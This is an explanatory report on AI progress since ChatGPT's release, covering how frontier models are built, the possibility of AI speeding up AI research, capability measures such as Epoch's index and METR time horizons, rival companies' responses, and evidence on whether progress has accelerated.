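# AI progress since ChatGPT and the use of AI to build new AI models

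## What was ChatGPT, and how could AI help to build AI?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies compete to build them. Those companies now also use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare the training of the next model. If better models speed up this work, AI progress could become self-reinforcing, and because of that possibility, progress since ChatGPT's release has been closely measured and debated.

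The first ChatGPT was built from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early in 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI turned that model into a conversational assistant in three steps. First, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, trainers ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher predicted ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI had already used it, with slightly different data, to train an earlier model, InstructGPT.

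The training did change how the model responded. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT accepted the premise and answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. But OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still produced confident falsehoods, long-winded answers, and replies that changed when the user rephrased the question. At the launch, VentureBeat covered ChatGPT as another member of the GPT-3.5 series, alongside the text model davinci-003. Developers could already use OpenAI's language models through a programming interface. The November 2022 release was new less for its capability than for giving the public a free chat window that required no programming.

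### How a company makes a frontier model

To build a new model, teams first collect data such as text, code and images, filter out what is useless or harmful, and decide how much of each kind to use. Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, a program compares the prediction with the real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make its predictions slightly better. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model has learned a great deal about language and many facts, but it is still poor at following instructions.

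Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. ChatGPT's rewards came from human preferences. Developers have since added tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software that must pass tests. Staff evaluate the model's abilities, reliability and dangerous behaviour, fix what they can, and release it. The release can come well after the model becomes useful to its developer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with AI companies, officials and academics, says that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

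Researchers run many experiments alongside this sequence. They try a new data mixture or training method on small models first, because a failed idea in the main run wastes a lot of money. Toner and colleagues divide the labour roughly by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep the runs from crashing, look for bugs, improve efficiency and build datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap. Together they make up most of what people mean by AI research and development (AI R&D), although Toner and colleagues' definition also includes designing better chips.

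AI progress depends on compute, data and research. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run experiments and operate finished models. Developers can usually improve a model without any new ideas by training it on more chips. Research leads to better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute. Researchers call these gains software progress.

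### The feedback loop

An AI model can help at almost any point in this process. It can write the code for an experiment, grade training examples, invent practice tasks for RL, or suggest what to try next. Each of these adds research work or data, and a model that makes training code more efficient also gets more out of the same compute. The improved successor then helps more with the model after it. This feedback loop exists in a weak form as soon as the help is useful.

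The full form of AI building AI is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines RSI in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable.

The British mathematician Irving John Good described in 1965 how machines could help build better machines, in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left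 human intelligence far behind. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected this to require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, which is not how OpenAI developed GPT-3.5.

The first steps of the argument are hard to fault, but the last is weak. Even if a machine could design a better machine, it doesn't follow how much better the new one would be, how soon it would arrive, or how many experiments it would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may slow down instead of exploding. Good also started from a machine that already beat people at everything. Today's models beat people at only some parts of AI development, so people are still involved, and the outcome is harder to derive from a definition.

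Toner and colleagues write that some observers see today's use of AI in research as the early stages of Good's loop. Others see it as mundane, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. That comparison is a reason for caution, since programming languages also helped people build better programming languages without causing an intelligence explosion. Unlike AI, however, programming languages can't propose experiments. Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

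### Three kinds of speed

Faster coding speeds up AI research by less than it speeds up the coding, because coding is only part of the work. A researcher might spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 waiting for training runs to finish. If an AI assistant lets her code four times faster, the coding takes 5 hours and the waiting still takes 20, so she finishes the week's work in 25 hours, or 1.6 times faster. Even an assistant that wrote code instantly would only double her speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that does not speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Anthropic has seen the same effect across its organisation, where human review became a bottleneck once AI began to produce so much of the code.

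The 1.6 figure is an *individual speed-up*, which is how much faster one person finishes given work with AI than without it. *Total research output*, the amount of useful research that a whole company gets done, can change by a different amount. Our researcher might start a second project while she waits, which would raise her output by more than her speed on the first. If all her colleagues do the same, they queue for the same chips, and the company gains less than any of them expected.

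Output is also hard to measure. Lines of code are easy to count, but METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, lists several reasons why the count can be misleading. AI may need more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function. People may use it to write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, and that is worth perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as their normal work. Some may also produce code that adds nothing to the research, because producing it has become fun. A separate survey of technical workers by METR (2026) therefore distinguished "speed" from "value", which it defined as whatever the workers, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

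The *progress multiplier*, the quantity that matters for the feedback loop, is how much faster models improve with AI assistance than without it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has worked out how much AI must speed up people's work to raise this multiplier. For AI to double the overall rate of improvement while the supply of compute grows as before, software progress has to more than double, because compute accounts for part of the improvement and has not accelerated. If the two had contributed equally, software progress would have to triple. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the requirement at about 2.5 to 3 times and uses a range of 2 to 3 in her calculations to allow for uncertainty.

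Researchers' labour is in turn only one ingredient of software progress, because ideas need testing and tests need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and multiply together, so software progress grows with the square root of labour when experiment compute is fixed. Doubling software progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. On these assumptions, researchers have to work four to nine times faster for models to improve twice as fast. METR's analysis of code output contains a compatible guess, that doubling overall R&D would require researchers to be about 3.5 times faster. Nobody has measured the assumed exponents well, so these multiples are much less certain than the claim that researchers must speed up by more than progress does.

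Cotra cautions that "ten times faster" means each researcher would think, read and type at ten times the speed, as if they lived through ten days for every day outside. Ten extra colleagues would not have the same effect, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much valuable work as one person.

Published multipliers also differ in what they measure. The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, defines its "AI R&D progress multiplier" as how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI than with humans working alone. This excludes growth in training compute, so a multiplier of two would mean that models improve less than twice as fast overall.

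### Two yardsticks for progress

The rate of AI progress is hard to measure with a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they solve some of its problems and fail others, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

The research group Epoch AI gets around this with a capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joined 41 benchmarks on one scale as of June 2026. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumes that

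expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but as a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A statistical procedure finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the procedure can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

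The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. Epoch AI notes that a score on its own is an abstract number. A model at 150 is not 15 per cent cleverer than one at 130, and equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in capability only under the formula above. The index also does not measure skills that its benchmarks leave out, and the ability to judge which research problem is worth a month of computing time is hard to test in a benchmark.

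METR's time horizon has more intuitive units. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses expert estimates for the remaining tasks. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds.

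A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. The model is usually much quicker than the person. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

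The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can grade them, whereas much real work depends on colleagues, prior context and changing goals. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The same researcher warns against converting a horizon directly into a research speed-up, because that would require knowing how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it and checking its work. Some jobs are also not worth handing over unless the model succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

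The estimates have also become less precise. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little to set an upper limit. METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

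### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Fast progress is easy to mistake for accelerating progress, particularly on a chart of time horizons. A horizon that doubles every seven months goes from one hour to two, then to four, then to eight. Each gain is larger than the last, but researchers call this a steady exponential trend because the doubling time stays the same. Progress accelerates when the doubling time shrinks, say from seven months to four. On the capability index, steady progress is a constant number of points gained per year, and acceleration is an increase in that number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting acceleration as one use of its method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for it by fitting a straight line and several bending curves to the early part of the record and comparing how well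 each predicts the results of later models.

Even a clear bend in the trend line would not show what caused it. A company that suddenly buys far more compute can produce a steeper line with a progress multiplier of one. The opposite case, in which AI speeds up research but the line stays straight, is easier to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to maintain the existing pace. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out and the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI assistance makes up the difference. The chart would then show a straight line even though the progress multiplier is two.

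Telling these cases apart requires evidence from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates or the consequences of that automation. They want developers to track, among other things, how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital.

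## How did rival developers respond to ChatGPT?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least three of its competitors already had chatbots. Google and Anthropic had kept theirs from the public, and Meta had released one that attracted little interest. Because they already had the technology, these companies had to decide what to release, how soon, and how many people and how much money to commit to it.

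### The chatbots that already existed

Google's chatbot began as a side project of an engineer, Daniel De Freitas. His team wanted at least a limited release, but management refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, later joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the public still could not use it. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year to start their own chatbot company. Google said that a research prototype is a long way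 from a reliable product that people can safely use every day.

Google was giving similar reasons just before ChatGPT appeared, when it did not yet have to explain falling behind. Four weeks before the launch, its vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that Google should not yet let people mass-produce text "without any controls", in an interview published after the launch (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue (Grant and Metz, The New York Times, December 2022), and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on advertisements. Both caution and self-interest favoured delay, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

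Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. On that reasoning, each advance by a competitor makes a release easier to justify, because the release adds less to what the public already has.

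Meta had launched BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT. *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI's ChatGPT* reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later called the bot "boring" and said this was "because it was made safe". For example, Meta had directed it to change the subject when a user asked about religion.

Competition had also pushed OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI's staff were unexpectedly told to release a chatbot fast. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising Roose's column, wrote that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

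### How many people used ChatGPT?

OpenAI's employees did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some of them bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that the number had reached one million within five days.

The best-known figure from the following weeks is much less certain. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) attributed the data behind the estimate to Similarweb, an analytics firm, which also put the daily average at about 13 million unique visitors. Neowin's *Analyst* noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the estimate. Two people with knowledge of the real figures told The New York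 Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day.

These numbers conflict, since 13 million different people cannot make only five million visits. Willison (2023) considered the insiders' figure much more reliable, because Similarweb bases its traffic estimates partly on people who have installed certain browser extensions. Even 30 million users in two months was remarkable for a product that OpenAI had quietly launched as a research preview.

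### Google's "code red"

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz compared to pulling the fire alarm. Citing a memo and an audio recording they had obtained, they reported that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. The reassignment was to last until a conference in May 2023.

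It is unclear who gave the order. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* credited Pichai, as have most later accounts. Pichai denied it in an interview covered in The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), which attributed the order only to someone in management. Whoever gave it, there is evidence that staff moved.

At a staff meeting that month, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity by holding LaMDA back. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because it had more reputation to lose, according to Entrepreneur, which cited CNBC. By the end of January, CNBC had reported on an internal memo asking one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", O'Brien noted. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had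 stepped back from the company years earlier, joined meetings on its AI strategy. Managers also wanted to add generative AI within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*.

### Microsoft's money, Bing and Bard

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and Google's competitor, announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. Microsoft (2023) described this as the third phase of their partnership, after investments in 2019 and 2021. It also promised to build more specialised supercomputers for OpenAI's research, so much of the support would take the form of compute.

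Many later accounts put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $10 billion. That figure may well be correct, but Microsoft did not disclose an amount, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) reported at the time. Thurrott's *Microsoft Officially Extends Partnership With OpenAI* traced the figure to the news site Semafor. The investment also extended a relationship that was more than three years old, and Microsoft's announcement does not show how much smaller or later the investment would have been without ChatGPT.

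Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, in early February. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. In Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai said that "trusted testers" would get Bard at once and the public would get it "in the coming weeks". The first version ran on a small LaMDA model, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Google told reporters that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products. Given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect.

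Microsoft's and Google's February previews both contained factual errors, and Microsoft limited the length of Bing's chats after users reported disturbing conversations. Google opened Bard to the public in March, and its *Try Bard and share your feedback* called the product an "early experiment". Reviews were lukewarm. Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars and said Google would soon switch it to a stronger model.

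Records from the time suggest that ChatGPT brought Bard's release forward by more than Pichai's later account implies. Google had turned down a release for years, Ghahramani was still arguing against a wide one in November 2022, and the company then had to move whole teams to produce Bard. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports Pichai saying in 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that in 2022 the product still had too many problems. Taken literally, this would mean that ChatGPT hardly changed the date, because Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT. But Pichai also said in 2025 that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he knew "the window had shifted", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. That remark fits better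 with the view that public acceptance of an imperfect chatbot changed Google's decision.

### Did companies shorten their safety checks?

The most detailed evidence is about Google. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on interviews with 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Google scored new products in several categories before release. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her group that Google might have to accept some lower scores to release products faster. Child safety would still require 100 per cent, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

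Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the public launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said Bard's instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch, and nearly 7,000 colleagues saw it. Members of Gennai's team then submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it.

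Gennai disputed this account. She said she had added further risks to the team's list and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But neither Gennai nor Google denied that the company had launched Bard after reviewers considered it unready.

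According to a Google presentation that The New York Times reviewed, the company had set up a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees responsible for fairness and ethics to approve products sooner, and it planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a forum post quoting the Times report, also records the public reaction of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. Altman was a competitor, and his promise is not evidence about OpenAI's own testing.

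The reports are good evidence that Google lowered its threshold for release after ChatGPT, but they do not measure how many days of testing it cut. ChatGPT put more pressure on a review system that was already weak. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were already almost entirely voluntary, and Google had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team by February 2021.

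### New competitors and a request to stop

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone leaked the model files online within about a week, and programmers outside Meta were soon running and modifying them. LLaMA may not have been a response to ChatGPT, since Meta had already shared a large language model with researchers in May 2022. But the leak affected competition because small groups could now build on a capable model without paying to train one.

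In early February, Roose, citing Reuters, wrote that the Chinese search company Baidu was also preparing to launch a chatbot similar to ChatGPT in March. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March using recorded demonstrations, and opened it to the general public at the end of August. It had been developing the Ernie models since 2019, so ChatGPT explains the timing of the product better than it explains the technology.

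Other developers became more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. In 2017, by contrast, Google researchers had published the design of the transformer, which OpenAI used to build its GPT models. Also in March 2023, Anthropic stated that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress, though it did not present this policy as a reaction to ChatGPT.

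Late that month, nearly 2,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) explained that the pause would apply only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. They also quoted OpenAI's February statement that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and argued that this point had arrived.

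Pichai said the letter's spirit was good but did not commit Google to a pause. When an interviewer asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on. He saw no effective way to pause without government involvement. A company that stops alone loses ground and may not slow the field much. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop, even if all would prefer a joint pause. None of the leading developers announced a pause.

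Elon Musk signed the letter while preparing to start a competing AI company. He had helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. By early March, Fox Business had carried reports that he wanted to build an alternative to ChatGPT. He incorporated xAI that same month, announced it in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Google's largest organisational change came in April 2023, when it merged Google Brain, its main AI research group, with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. DeepMind had until then operated as a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which had thousands of staff. Decoder's interview *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023) covered the new unit a few weeks later. The merger could have had other motives,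 but it gave Google one large group, instead of two, to build its next model, Gemini.

### The lead changes hands

*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Gemini matched ChatGPT on a series of benchmarks by December 2023. Gemini's public reputation took longer to recover. In early 2024, Gemini generated historically absurd pictures, including black Vikings, because Google had overcorrected while trying to prevent offensive images. A few months later, Google's AI search answers advised people to put glue on pizza.

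The next serious challenge came from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and let anyone download it. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, published that November, says that DeepSeek's models matched OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost and that the chipmaker Nvidia's share price plunged. The widely repeated cost figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, and excluded earlier research and experiments. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI declared a code red over DeepSeek and another over Anthropic's Claude.

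Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and this time it put the new model into many of its products, including its search engine, on the first day. Gemini's app had 650 million monthly users by then, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. OpenAI was still well ahead in users, but Gemini 3 threatened its position as the maker of the best model.

In a memo to OpenAI's staff on 1 December 2025, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed advertising, an expansion of its shopping features and, to a lesser extent, work on agents. It had counted on several of these for revenue. The company planned for the code red to last eight weeks, longer than its earlier ones because of the holidays, and to end in late January with a second major product update.

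OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks and a new image generator on 16 December. Kahn and colleagues wrote that GPT-5.2 put the company back on top of many closely watched benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its release date was not directly related to the code red, though the extra staff and attention had helped with the launch. Altman had already written in his memo that a new model, due the following week, had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests, which supports her account.

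## Did AI progress speed up after ChatGPT, and was ChatGPT the cause?

AI progress sped up after ChatGPT, but only about a year and a half later. Investors and chip buyers reacted in 2023, while the best models kept improving at roughly their old rate until 2024. The speed-up then coincided with a new way of training models. Spending in 2023 may have helped pay for that work, so it is much harder to establish whether ChatGPT caused the speed-up than to show that it happened.

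### Investment, chips and training compute

Private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release. It reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics about the field. Total private investment in AI fell that year, so investors were partly moving money out of other kinds of AI. The next edition reported $33.9 billion for generative AI in 2024, a rise of 19 per cent, so the pattern over the first two years looks more like a single jump than a lasting increase in the growth rate. Developers' own spending has climbed much faster since. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

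Chip buyers also reacted strongly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia's new H100 chip led the surge. Growth has since settled at about 2.5 times a year.

However, growth in the compute used for the largest training runs did not speed up in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* cites growth of about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. That earlier figure covers notable machine-learning models of every kind, so the difference is not good evidence of an acceleration.

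Comparing individual models also gives no sign that training runs began to grow faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The number of operations therefore grew about 4.5 times a year. From GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4, which took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations and came out in July 2025, it grew about 3.9 times a year. The GPT-4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

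Chip sales could surge without changing this trend because developers also need chips to run experiments and answer users, and ChatGPT had suddenly brought OpenAI many users. Steady growth also becomes harder to pay for. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so if a leading training run costs $40 million today, its equivalent three years later costs about $1.7 billion. Research budgets might not have covered that without a popular product, so ChatGPT may have kept the trend from flattening.

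### More releases, smaller steps

The pace of releases changed more visibly. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and the summer of 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder.

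The time between OpenAI's numbered generations has hardly shrunk. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. But OpenAI now releases more models between generations. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had reached GPT-5.6 by July 2026.

Frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release the same year's work as one model or six. The gains from one leading model to the next have been smaller since GPT-4. To check whether the timing of releases had created a false appearance of acceleration, Epoch AI repeated its analysis of capability trends with values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held.

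### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI has tested the ECI for a change of slope several times. One of these analyses, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, began with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines joined at a bend. The best-fitting bend was at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

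Seventeen data points are too few to date the bend precisely. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90 per cent interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, four months before the interval for the date begins. But the index could not have shown a change in that month, because no model set a new record between GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022, and GPT-4 a year later.

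The best score barely rose in the year after GPT-4's release, even though Google merged its AI laboratories and investors multiplied their spending on generative AI. In the latest version of the data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, released almost twelve months later, scores 126.5. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 had been so far ahead that its competitors spent the year catching up. Both scores are also uncertain by several points. Still, the small gain is evidence against the view that ChatGPT made models improve faster straight away.

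OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well eight possible curves fit four measures of capability. On three of them (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the ECI with data from 1 September 2026 and found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

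The method may have placed the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, so the gap does not necessarily count against this explanation. The earlier analysis required its two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September could only appear as a bend some time before it. The later analysis allowed a jump, and on its trend lines reasoning models were already between four and five points above the others in the month they appeared.

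However, other curves fitted the three measures nearly as well. All three also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than a general index implies.

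A change in the pace of software progress is harder to date than a change in the other series. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That average mostly covers years before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the rate changed afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the ECI's method to derive a rate consistent with such earlier work. The best evidence of a change is indirect. If capabilities began improving twice as fast while training compute grew at its old rate, the difference probably came from better methods and the extra compute that reasoning models use while they answer.

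### The time horizon, worked through

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-tested 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole series was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the difference came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by about a third and raised the one for GPT-5 by about half. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days.

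The seven-month figure is an average that includes the recent, faster years, though it is often used as the rate before ChatGPT. Only three models in the series, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, are older than ChatGPT. They suggest a doubling time of roughly seven months, but three models are a weak baseline.

For example, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, in February 2026. The horizon became 180 times longer, which is about 7.5 doublings, in 35 months, so each doubling took an average of 4.7 months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide interval, 5 to 66 hours, which puts the doubling time anywhere between 3.5 and 5.6 months.

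The average conceals an uneven pace. These are the horizons that Lee reports, with the doubling times that follow from them:

| Step | Doublings | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (30 seconds) to GPT-4 (4 minutes) | 3.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 to o1 (40 minutes) | 3.3 | 21.2 | 6.4 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (3 hours) | 2.2 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

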